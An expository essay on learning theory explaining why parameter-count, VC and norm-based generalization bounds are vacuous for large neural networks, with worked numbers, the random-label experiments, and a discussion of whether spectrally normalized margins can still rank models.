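# Why generalization bounds are vacuous for large neural networks, and whether complexity measures can still rank models

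## What a generalization bound says

Generalization is a trained model's ability to predict correctly on examples that played no part in its training. A generalization bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory that puts an upper limit on how much worse the model does on such examples than on its training data. For decades, practitioners took these theorems to mean that they should keep models small, restrain them during training, and avoid fitting the training data perfectly, but modern neural networks predict well without any of these precautions.

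In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, an image-classification network, on CIFAR-10. This standard collection has 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories such as cars and cats, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network had 1,649,402 parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), about 33 for every training image. After training, it classified all the training images and 89.05 percent of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. Without the usual techniques against overfitting, it still reached 85.75 percent on the test images. This network is not large by the standards of the field. *Rethinking generalization of classifiers in separable classes scenarios and over-parameterized regimes* (2024) uses an 11.2-million-parameter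 network, also trained to zero error, on the same pictures.

Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, compares fitting a network's weights to solving a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Many settings of the weights fit the training images perfectly. Some capture what a cat looks like, and others only memorize the images. Training error is zero for both kinds, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

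### Errors, gaps and classes

Suppose n training examples, each an image with its correct label, come independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. The *training error* of a function h, written train(h), is the share of them that h gets wrong. Its *test error*, test(h), is the probability that h errs on a new example from the same distribution. A test set gives only an estimate of this probability. The *generalization gap* is test(h) − train(h). For the Inception network, the training error is 0 and the estimated test error is 10.95 percent, so the estimated gap is 10.95 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call the gap "generalization error", but *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses that phrase for the test error.

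The *hypothesis class* H is the set of functions the learning method can choose from. For a neural network, it normally contains every function the architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. A model is *overparameterized* when it has more parameters than training examples.

### One function, fixed in advance

Take a single function that somebody wrote down before seeing any data. Each training example is then a trial with two outcomes, mistake or no mistake, and the probability of a mistake is exactly the test error. The training error is the average of n independent trials, like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its mean:

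P( test(h) − train(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Call the right-hand side δ, the risk of failure that one is willing to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

test(h) − train(h) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.0055, or roughly half a percentage point. It does not depend on the number of parameters, so a network with a trillion weights would get the same guarantee, as long as the weights were fixed before the data was drawn.

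Test sets are trustworthy for the same reason. The network is already fixed when we measure its error on the test images, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with n = 10,000 and gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. If nobody used the test images to choose the network, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the Inception network's true test error is below about 12.2 percent.

The inequality does not apply to the trained network's error on its training images. Training selected this network because it did well on those images, so its errors on them are not independent trials with the right mean. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) explain in *Deep learning* that the training error of a function chosen from the data is a biased estimate of its test error, and that the law of large numbers does not directly apply. Nagarajan presents using the trained network in place of h as an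 instructive mistake. It would imply a gap of at most half a point, but the measured gap is nearly eleven points.

*Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a function stores the training set, returns the stored label for any input in that set, and answers "17" to everything else. Its training error is zero. If the correct labels are +1 and −1 and inputs practically never repeat, its test error is 100 percent.

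Choosing a function for its low training error can make that error misleading, even without memorization. If 1,000 functions label pictures "cat" or "not cat" by independent coin flips, each has a test error of 50 percent. With a training set of only ten pictures, each also has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all ten correctly. The chance that at least one function does so is about 62 percent, and a method that looks for low training error will pick such a function. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for every function on the list. It guarantees that most training sets are representative for any given function, but a given training set can still be unrepresentative for some of the functions.

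### The finite-class bound

The usual remedy is to demand exactly that. Suppose that H contains a finite number of functions, |H|, and that its membership does not depend on the data. For each h in H, call it a bad event when the gap of h is ε or more. By Hoeffding's inequality each bad event has probability at most exp(−2nε²). The *union bound*, an elementary rule of probability, limits the chance that at least one of several events happens to the sum of their separate probabilities. So

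P( some h in H has a gap of at least ε ) ≤ |H| · exp(−2nε²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and take logarithms, which gives 2nε² = ln|H| + ln(1/δ). Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

test(h) − train(h) ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Since this holds for all the functions together, it holds for whichever one the training procedure returns. (A version that also limits how far the test error can fall *below* the training error has 2|H| in place of |H|.)

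The new term, ln|H|, accounts for having chosen the function from a class H. The logarithm keeps the term small at first as the class grows. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.5 percentage points for one function, 1.3 for a million functions and 4.8 for 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets ln|H| as the length of the message needed to single out one member of the class. If a function with a short description fits many examples, it is unlikely to do so by luck.

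For functions with no training errors, Zhao derives a tighter bound. A function whose test error exceeds ε makes no mistakes on n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). The same union bound then limits the test error to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n, with no square root. For a million functions and 50,000 examples, the limit is 0.03 percentage points instead of 1.3. The improvement is large when the class is small, but the bound still depends on ln|H|.

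The union bound makes the derivation loose because it adds up the probabilities of the bad events as though no two of them ever happened together. Two networks that differ slightly in one weight make nearly the same mistakes, so their bad events nearly coincide, but the sum counts both in full.

One can also assign each function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and give it a share P(h)·δ of the allowed failure probability δ. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)), and H can even be an infinite list, as Wilson (2025) stresses in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Equal weights give back the finite-class bound. With unequal weights, a function with a high weight gets a tighter guarantee than those with lower weights, however large the class is.

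### Classes with infinitely many functions

The finite-class bound establishes *uniform convergence*, which means that, with high probability, training error and test error are close for every function in the class simultaneously. In symbols, the largest value of |test(h) − train(h)| over all h in H is small. Telgarsky calls this a brute-force approach because it may control far more than is necessary, since training produces only one function. But Bartlett and colleagues point out that for classification nobody can improve on it by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions about how the data arise. For some distributions, no learning method can avoid the worst case over the class.

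A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, which makes ln|H| infinite. Counting labelings instead of functions avoids this problem. The proof compares the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Only the functions' values on the 2n points in the two samples matter, so functions that agree on all of them count as one.

How many labelings a class can produce depends on its *VC dimension*, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. For problems with two labels, it is the largest number d such that the class can produce all 2ᵈ possible labelings of some set of d points. One such set is enough. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Beyond d points the number of labelings stops doubling with each new point. By a result called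 the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it is at most (en/d)ᵈ for n points, where e is the base of natural logarithms, and this grows only polynomially in n. The logarithm of this count takes over the role of ln|H|. In the form that Valle-Pérez and Louis give, with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

|test(h) − train(h)| ≤ C · √( (VC(H) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where C is a fixed constant. The VC dimension often grows with the number of parameters, but the two are different things. The functions that return the sign of sin(ax) have a single parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any pattern of labels on well-chosen points.

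*Rademacher complexity* measures more directly how well a class can fit noise. Keep the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, replace their labels with coin flips σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1, and find the function in H that agrees best with the flips. The average of the best agreement over all possible flips is the (empirical) Rademacher complexity:

R(H) = E_σ max over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)

Here E_σ is the average over the coin flips, and h takes the values +1 and −1. A class with one function scores 0, since a fixed function agrees with coin flips only by chance. A class that can produce every labeling of the training inputs scores 1. Unlike the VC dimension, this number depends on the training inputs. Telgarsky proves a general bound that, for functions of this kind, limits the gap to R(H) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

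Bartlett and colleagues also give a lower bound. The expected largest deviation in a class is at least its Rademacher complexity, up to constants and a small correction. A class that fits noise well therefore contains functions whose training error is badly misleading. The complexity of the class does not determine whether training on real labels ever produces one of these functions.

### Vacuous bounds, complexity measures and their uses

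No error rate exceeds 100 percent, so a bound at or above that level is true but rules nothing out. Such a bound is called *vacuous*. The finite-class bound becomes vacuous once ln|H| approaches 2n. For 50,000 images, that means a class so large that specifying one function takes about 144,000 bits. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) reports that uniform bounds over all the weight settings of a deep network are far past this point. A bound that is not vacuous can still be of little use. On CIFAR-10, for example, a guarantee of at most 95 percent error is not vacuous, but it is weaker than the 90 percent error expected from random guessing.

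A generalization bound is a proven inequality, whereas a *complexity measure* is a number meant to be larger when the generalization gap is larger. It is computed from a trained model, its training data or its training run, without held-out data. Many complexity measures are derived from bounds by keeping the term that varies from model to model, such as a parameter count or the size of the weights, and discarding the constants and the confidence term. The proof applies only to the whole inequality, so experiments are needed to test whether the remaining term follows the gap. Other measures begin as an intuition, and a theorem may or may not follow. Wilson notes that neither Rademacher complexity nor effective dimensionality (a count of the directions in which changing the weights noticeably raises the loss) is itself a generalization bound, though both can be used in one.

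What makes a bound good depends on its purpose. For certifying a model, for instance before a high-stakes use, the numerical value is what matters, and a vacuous bound is useless. A held-out test set certifies a model very well, but it does not explain why the model generalizes. As Nagarajan remarks, it amounts to saying that the network does well on unseen data because it does well on held-out data. An explanation should use no more information than the learning method had, and Nagarajan suggests judging it by whether the bound changes with the true gap, decreasing as the training set grows and increasing as the labels get noisier. By that standard, a bound with an absurd numerical value may still be informative. Valle-Pérez and Louis also separate these two demands in their list of seven requirements for a theory of generalization. Four require the predicted error to change correctly with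 the data's complexity, the training set size, the architecture and the training algorithm. The other three require the bound to be non-vacuous, easy to compute and rigorous.

Bounds can also be used to predict which of several networks will generalize best. Only the order of the bounds matters for this purpose. Multiplying every bound by a thousand does not change the ranking, so a vacuous bound could in principle rank networks perfectly. Even a tight bound could put two similar networks in the wrong order.

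## Why bounds based on network size exceed 100 percent error

### Counting the settings of the weights

A computer stores each weight of a network in a fixed number of bits, commonly 32. A network with W weights therefore has at most 2^(32W) different settings, so its hypothesis class is finite and the finite-class bound applies. The term ln|H| is 32W · ln 2, or about 22.2 per weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

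test(h) − train(h) ≤ √( (22.2·W + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

For a network with a million weights, 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 22.2 million and the denominator is 100,000. The square root of their ratio gives a bound of about 15, or 1,500 percent error. For the small Inception network, which has 1.65 million weights, the bound is about 1,900 percent, while the measured gap was 11 percentage points.

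The bound drops below 100 percent only for networks with fewer than about 4,500 weights. A bound of at most ten percentage points would allow only 45 weights, but a single unit that reads every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture needs 3,072. More data lowers the bound slowly. With a million weights, it falls below 100 percent at about 11 million images and reaches ten percentage points at about 1.1 billion.

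The normally sharper bound for functions with no training errors is worse here because it lacks the square root that would shrink a ratio far above 1. For a million weights, it comes to about 44,000 percent.

A network may not need 32 bits per weight, but even with one bit per weight, the bound for a million weights is about 260 percent. Many settings of the weights also compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Counting such duplicates only once barely lowers the bound. The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained has one hidden layer of 512 units and 1,209,866 weights, so ln|H| is about 26.8 million at 32 bits per weight. The logarithm of the number of ways to order 512 units is about 2,700, so removing these duplicates lowers ln|H| by about 0.01 percent.

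### The VC dimension of ReLU networks

The VC dimension depends on labelings, so duplicate settings and the precision of the weights do not inflate it. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, its size is known almost exactly. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, consider the largest VC dimension d(W, L) that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers can have. They prove that

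c · W·L·log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C · W·L·log W

for some constants c and C. In practice networks have far fewer layers than weights, and then the two sides differ only by a constant factor. Doubling the number of weights slightly more than doubles the VC dimension, and so does spreading the same number of weights over twice as many layers, apart from the logarithm. Depth has no such effect when the units output only a few fixed values. The VC dimension then grows as W·log W, however many layers there are.

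The proof of the lower limit shows why depth matters. It arranges the points to be labelled in a table and writes each row's desired labels, zeros and ones, as the binary digits of one weight. The network's first layer selects the weight for a point's row, and the later layers remove digits until they reach the one for the point's column. With more layers the network can read more digits, so each weight can store more labels. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues extract several digits at a time where earlier work extracted one, which gains the logarithmic factor. Weights near the input contribute more to their upper limit, where L can be replaced by the average number of layers between a weight and the output.

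The construction needs weights with very many digits. A network with W weights of 32 bits each has a VC dimension of at most 32W, because a finite class can't produce more labelings than it has functions. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) describes capacity in this case as linear in the number of parameters. That capacity is still far too large for the bound to fall below 100 percent error.

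In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) calculated upper limits on the VC dimension of six networks trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, and the limits ranged from 26 million to 187 million. A network with two hidden layers of 600 units had a higher limit (66 million) than one with a single layer of 1,200 units (56 million), although it had fewer parameters. Substituting these limits for VC(H) in the VC bound gives a square root between 22 and 58, or 2,200 to 5,800 percent, before multiplication by the constant. The networks' test errors were between 1.3 and 1.8 percent.

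Dziugaite and Roy point out that the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least the number of its parameters, so a guarantee for the whole class needs at least as many training examples as parameters. On MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, a first layer with 72 hidden units has 56,448 weights, more than the number of training images. A large upper limit on the VC dimension would not prove that the bound must fail, because the limit itself could be too high.

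### Training on random labels

Even when a network's VC dimension is high, training might never find weights that produce arbitrary labelings. The network's *nominal* capacity is the capacity of the set of all functions it can compute, and its *effective* capacity is that of the functions training can reach. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the hope that effective capacity is small enough for the classical bounds to explain good generalization. A network with small effective capacity would, however, fail to fit labels that follow no pattern.

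Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the label of every training image with a random one. They kept the images, the architecture, the optimizer and its settings the same. The random labels stayed fixed during training, so a network could memorize them, but it could learn nothing from them about new images.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks trained without explicit regularization (the usual techniques against overfitting).

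| Network and data | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

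All five networks fitted the random labels almost as well as the true ones, and their accuracy on test images fell to chance, which is 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 percent on ImageNet. For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy rose from about 14 points to about 90. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust any settings for the random labels, and they think some tuning would probably bring training accuracy on ImageNet with random labels to 100 percent.

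The networks also reached zero training error when the pixels of each image were shuffled in a different random order, and even when the images were pure noise. These inputs took less time to fit than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than two pictures of cats do. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They had evidently learned the pattern that remained while memorizing the random labels.

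Explicit regularization, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) and dropout (switching off random units during training), does not explain the difference between true and random labels. Weight decay and augmentation raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points. On ImageNet, all three techniques together raised it from 59.80 to 77.84 percent, and augmentation alone raised it to 72.95. But networks generalize far better than chance even without regularization. Regularization also does not reliably prevent memorization. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18 percent of the random ImageNet labels. The small AlexNet with weight decay, however, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

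Fitting arbitrary labels does not even take an especially large network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can give any desired outputs to n different inputs of d numbers each. The construction goes as follows:

1. Use d weights to project the inputs onto a line, in a direction that gives each of them a different position.
2. Give the network n hidden units, and set their thresholds so that the first lies before the first input and each of the others lies between two neighbouring inputs. The first input then activates only the first unit, the second input activates the first two, and so on.
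3. Choose the first unit's output weight so that the first input gets its desired value. Then choose the second unit's output weight to correct the value of the second input, which does not disturb the first, and continue to the end of the line.

A two-layer ReLU network with 102,352 weights can fit any labeling of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 2,352 numbers each. The networks in their experiments had more than ten times as many weights.

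### What the experiment rules out

A class that can produce every labeling of the training inputs has the highest possible Rademacher complexity, 1, because it contains a function that matches any set of coin flips exactly. Dziugaite and Roy came close to measuring this complexity when they trained a network with 600 hidden units on MNIST images with coin-flip labels. The network got 0.7 percent of its training labels wrong, so its agreement with the flips was 1 − 2 × 0.007 = 0.986. With 55,000 flips, the best agreement hardly varies between sets of flips, so the Rademacher complexity of the class must be about 0.98 or more. The confidence term of the Rademacher bound adds nearly 0.02, bringing the bound to about 100 percent. When they trained the same architecture on the true labels, the gap between training and test error was 1.7 percentage points.

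Measuring the hypothesis class more precisely would not help. A bound that depends only on the class, the number of examples and δ must hold for every distribution of examples, including one with random labels. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of about 90 points, so the bound must be at least about that high. The class is the same with true labels, so the bound is also the same. It therefore guarantees nothing better than guessing, although the measured gap with true labels is 14 points.

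A bound that covers every function in the class must be even closer to 100 percent. By the theorem above, a two-layer network with 1.65 million weights can fit any labeling of a pool of 820,000 pictures. Suppose all examples are drawn uniformly from this pool. A training set of 50,000 covers at most about 6 percent of it. Some setting of the weights labels those pictures correctly and all the others incorrectly, so the training error is zero and the test error is at least about 94 percent. With more weights, the pool can be larger, and this test error approaches 100 percent.

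The argument also applies to bounds that use the training images but ignore their labels, since the experiment did not change the images. It also covers some bounds based on the training method. A method has *uniform stability* if replacing one training example never changes the loss on any input by much. This property is defined over all possible training sets, so, as Zhang and colleagues observe, it is the same whether the labels are true or random.

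Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) conclude in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance may reveal "nothing at all" about test performance. But a bound may depend on the weights, which differ between the two Inception networks.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues explain that such a bound can work by applying the classical theory only to functions that score no higher than the trained network on a chosen complexity measure. This smaller class may have low capacity even if the full class can fit anything. For this to work, networks trained on true labels must score lower than those trained on random labels. They compared such pairs on subsets of CIFAR-10, using four measures of the size of the weights, adjusted for the scale of the network's outputs. All four were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the number of training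 images. These measures can therefore distinguish the two kinds of network, which parameter counts cannot do, but this does not make the resulting bounds numerically small.

Other kinds of bound also remain viable. Leroux and colleagues survey bounds that cover only the weight settings that training reaches on a particular data set. Wilson argues that bounds based on description length can accommodate the random-label result.

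The experiment does not contradict statistical learning theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that low capacity is necessary for a *guarantee* that holds for every data distribution. A high-capacity class can still generalize well on the distributions that occur in practice, but the theorems about classes do not explain why it does.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also argue that bounds on the gap between training and test error are vacuous when labels are noisy, but their argument supports a weaker conclusion. If even the best possible classifier errs on a share q of new examples, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least q, however much data it gets, so no valid bound can be below q. With 10 percent noise, this does not rule out a bound of 10 percentage points, which would be very informative.

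### When larger networks have smaller gaps

Bounds based on parameter counts are far too high, and they often fail to rise and fall with the true gap. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image-classification network, at different widths on CIFAR-10. Test error kept falling after the networks were large enough to fit the training data completely. From that point on, training error was zero and the gap equalled the test error, so the gap shrank while every bound based on size grew. They found the same with single-hidden-layer networks. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments on MNIST, the upper limit on the VC dimension rose sevenfold with no rise in test error.

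The CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues show that architecture can affect the generalization gap more than size does. The small Inception network has 1.65 million parameters and the network with three hidden layers has 1.74 million, so their finite-class bounds are nearly equal, at about 1,910 and 1,960 percent. Without regularization, their gaps were 14 and 48 points. The network with one hidden layer had the fewest parameters of the four architectures in the table, and so the lowest bound, but it had the largest gap, at 49 points.

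Larger networks do not always have lower test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe *double descent*, in which test error first falls and then rises as a model class grows, as classical theory suggests, until the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that size, test error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Treating a higher parameter count as a sign of higher error can therefore be right for models below this threshold but wrong for models above it.

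In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks to fit their data almost perfectly and found that parameter count was negatively correlated with the generalization gap. Bounds that grow with parameter count predict the opposite, but Wilson cites newer bounds that become tighter as parameters are added. Wilson also notes that many large language models are not overparameterized.

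## Bounds based on weight norms and margins

Norm-based bounds use the size of the learned weights, measured by a *norm*, instead of the number of parameters. They divide this norm by the *margin*, which measures how confidently the model fits its training data. A network with millions of small weights can therefore have a lower bound than one with thousands of large weights.

### The linear case

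A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and predicts +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. For an example with label y, the margin is y(w·x). It is positive if the prediction is right, and large if the score is also far from zero. The norm ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

The norm and the margin don't mean much separately, because multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies both by ten without changing any prediction. The margin divided by the norm stays the same, and it equals the distance from the example to the boundary between the two predictions. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues add a practical reason for using the two together, which is that the norm alone mostly reflects when training stopped. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification, keeps falling as the scores grow,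 so the norm keeps growing after the training error reaches zero, for as long as training continues.

The bound itself comes from Rademacher complexity. Take all weight vectors with norm at most Λ, and inputs of length at most B. The vector that agrees best with the coin flips σᵢ points in the direction of Σσᵢxᵢ, so the complexity is

(Λ/n) · E‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ (Λ/n) · √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ ΛB/√n

The first inequality holds because σᵢσⱼ averages to zero for two different examples, which leaves only the squared lengths. To get from scores to errors, the proof uses a loss that is 1 for negative margins, 0 for margins above a chosen threshold γ, and a straight line in between. The line has slope 1/γ, so the complexity grows by at most that factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

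test(w) ≤ train_γ(w) + 2ΛB/(γ√n) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where train_γ(w) is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ. The number of weights does not appear. For Λ = 10, B = 1, γ = 1 and 50,000 examples, the middle term is 8.9 percentage points, whether the classifier has a hundred weights or a billion.

### Why the norms of the layers multiply

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinearity such as the ReLU. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. If two inputs are ε apart and the layers have spectral norms s₁, …, s_L, the outputs are therefore at most ε · s₁ · s₂ ⋯ s_L apart. The product s₁ · s₂ ⋯ s_L is an upper limit on the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of the distance between two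 outputs to the distance between their inputs.

Ten layers of spectral norm 2 multiply the bound by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by more than a million, while ten layers of spectral norm 1.1 multiply it by only about 2.6. Since the bound shrinks with 1/√n, offsetting a factor of 1,024 takes about a million times as much data, provided the norms do not grow with the training set.

A large product does not loosen the bound if the margins grow in proportion. When every layer doubles the length of the signals it receives, the scores also grow by a factor of 1,024 and the ratio stays the same. But the spectral norm measures how much a layer stretches signals in the direction it stretches most, and signals from real images need not lie in that direction. If each layer lengthens them by a factor of only 1.2, the scores grow about sixfold, and the ratio of product to margin is about 165 times what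 it would be if every layer doubled them. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, note that the product is usually large compared with the signals that occur inside a network.

A useful bound must restrict the weight matrices as well as the Lipschitz constant. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out that a bound based on the Lipschitz constant alone grows exponentially with the input dimension. A function of 784 pixel values can change slowly everywhere and still take unrelated values in an enormous number of regions.

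### The spectrally normalized margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove a bound that does both. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network F and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

test(F) ≤ train_γ(F) + Õ( ‖X‖ · K(F) · ln m / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

where Õ leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. K(F) is the *spectral complexity* of the network:

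K(F) = ( ∏ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖_σ ) · ( Σ ( ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖_σ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The product and the sum run over the layers. The symbols have these meanings:

- train_γ(F) is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ. With several classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the best score of any other class.
- ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. If they all have length B, then ‖X‖/n equals B/√n, as in the linear case.
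- m is the largest number of inputs or units in any layer.
- Aᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, and ‖Aᵢ‖_σ is its spectral norm.
- ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the layer's nonlinearity, which is 1 for ReLUs.
- Mᵢ is a reference matrix, which must not depend on the data. It can be zero, or the identity for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input.
- ‖·‖₂,₁ here takes the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights and adds up these lengths over the units of the layer.

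The correction factor after the product arises because the proof makes the class finite by replacing each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. Each replacement introduces a small error. Earlier layers can enlarge the input to layer i, and later layers can amplify the error in its output, so the spectral norms of all the other layers multiply the size of Aᵢ − Mᵢ. The formula also includes layer i's norm in the product and divides by it to compensate, which gives the ratio. The powers 2/3 and 3/2 come from splitting the permitted total error among the layers in a way that keeps the lists short.

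Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky stress that the numbers of layers and units appear explicitly only in logarithms and in the ranges of the sums and products, but these numbers still affect the bound a great deal through the correction factor. For example, an artificial network might have ten layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, in which every matrix rotates its input vector and doubles the vector's length. With zero reference matrices, each ratio in the sum is 1,000, and the correction factor is 10^(3/2) × 1,000, or about 31,600. For images of length 1, the margin can be at most about 1,024, so dividing by it can at best cancel the product of spectral norms. With 50,000 images, that leaves 31,600/√50,000, or about 141, which is an error of 14,100 percent. The explicit constants and logarithms in the proof multiply this by roughly another 5,900. Trained matrices usually stretch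 some directions much more than others, which lowers the ratios, but the ratios would have to fall very far to bring the bound below 100 percent.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky show that the Rademacher complexity of all ReLU networks with a given product of spectral norms is at least proportional to that product, so a better proof could not simply drop it. They have no matching lower bound for the correction factor, which may therefore be reducible. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) derives a similar bound from how much random noise the weights can tolerate. This bound also multiplies only spectral norms across layers, so it avoids exponential growth with depth when those norms are close to one. According to Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, it never improves on their bound by more than logarithmic factors.

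### Margins under true and random labels

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used their theorem to decide how to scale margins rather than to report a percentage. They divided each training example's margin by K(F)‖X‖/n and compared the distributions of these normalized margins. A distribution further to the right has larger normalized margins and corresponds to a lower bound. They trained a version of AlexNet without any regularization, using plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights on small batches of examples.

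On CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked similar for true and random labels. After normalization, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. MNIST, on which many methods reach about 1 percent test error, had much larger normalized margins than CIFAR-10. With random labels, its normalized margins were slightly smaller than those of CIFAR-10 with random labels.

During training, the product of spectral norms at first followed the generalization gap closely, unlike the ordinary norm of the weights, but it kept growing after the gap levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth, and the distributions of normalized margins stabilized although the weights did not. Weight decay had no visible effect on these distributions, which fits its small effect on test error.

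Ledent and colleagues describe this bound and its PAC-Bayes relative as "largely vacuous by large margins". The 2017 paper is an early example of defending a loose bound by showing what it correlates with. The theorem supplied a formula for normalizing the margins, and the experiments supported using the normalized margins to compare networks. Comparing true with random labels is an easy test, however, because the generalization gaps differ so much. On CIFAR-100, which sorts similar pictures into 100 categories, the normalized margins with true labels were about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky consider this consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100. But a network trained on random labels learns nothing useful about new images, so a measure that gives both networks similar values misses an important difference.

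Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried two harder comparisons. In the first, they trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the correctly labelled images perfectly, but test error rose with the number of random labels, and so did the norms divided by the margin. These measures could therefore separate good from bad solutions to the same training problem.

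The other comparison varied the width of a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the training data, and wider networks had lower test error. All the norm measures fell as width increased to 128 units. Beyond that, some rose, and the others no longer explained the lower test error once they included the dependence on width that their bounds require. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) likewise finds that margin measures follow generalization in some settings but not in others.

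### Rescaling and path norms

Rescaling, like swapping hidden units, changes the weights of a ReLU network without changing its function. For any a > 0, multiplying a ReLU's input by a multiplies its output by a. So if we multiply one layer's weights (and biases, if it has them) by a and divide the next layer's weights by a, the network's output stays the same. But the sum of squared weights can change a lot. If each layer's squared weights add up to 1, rescaling with a = 10 raises the total for the two layers from 2 to 100.01. A measure that changes under rescaling can't explain generalization by itself, because the test error stays the same.

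The product of spectral norms passes this test, since the factors a and 1/a cancel. The correction factor also stays the same if the reference matrices are zero, because each ratio divides one norm of a matrix by another norm of the same matrix. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the same observation about the PAC-Bayes version of the bound. Nagarajan explains that a bound containing only the margin, with no such normalization, would be invalid, because scaling up the weights could make it arbitrarily small without changing any prediction.

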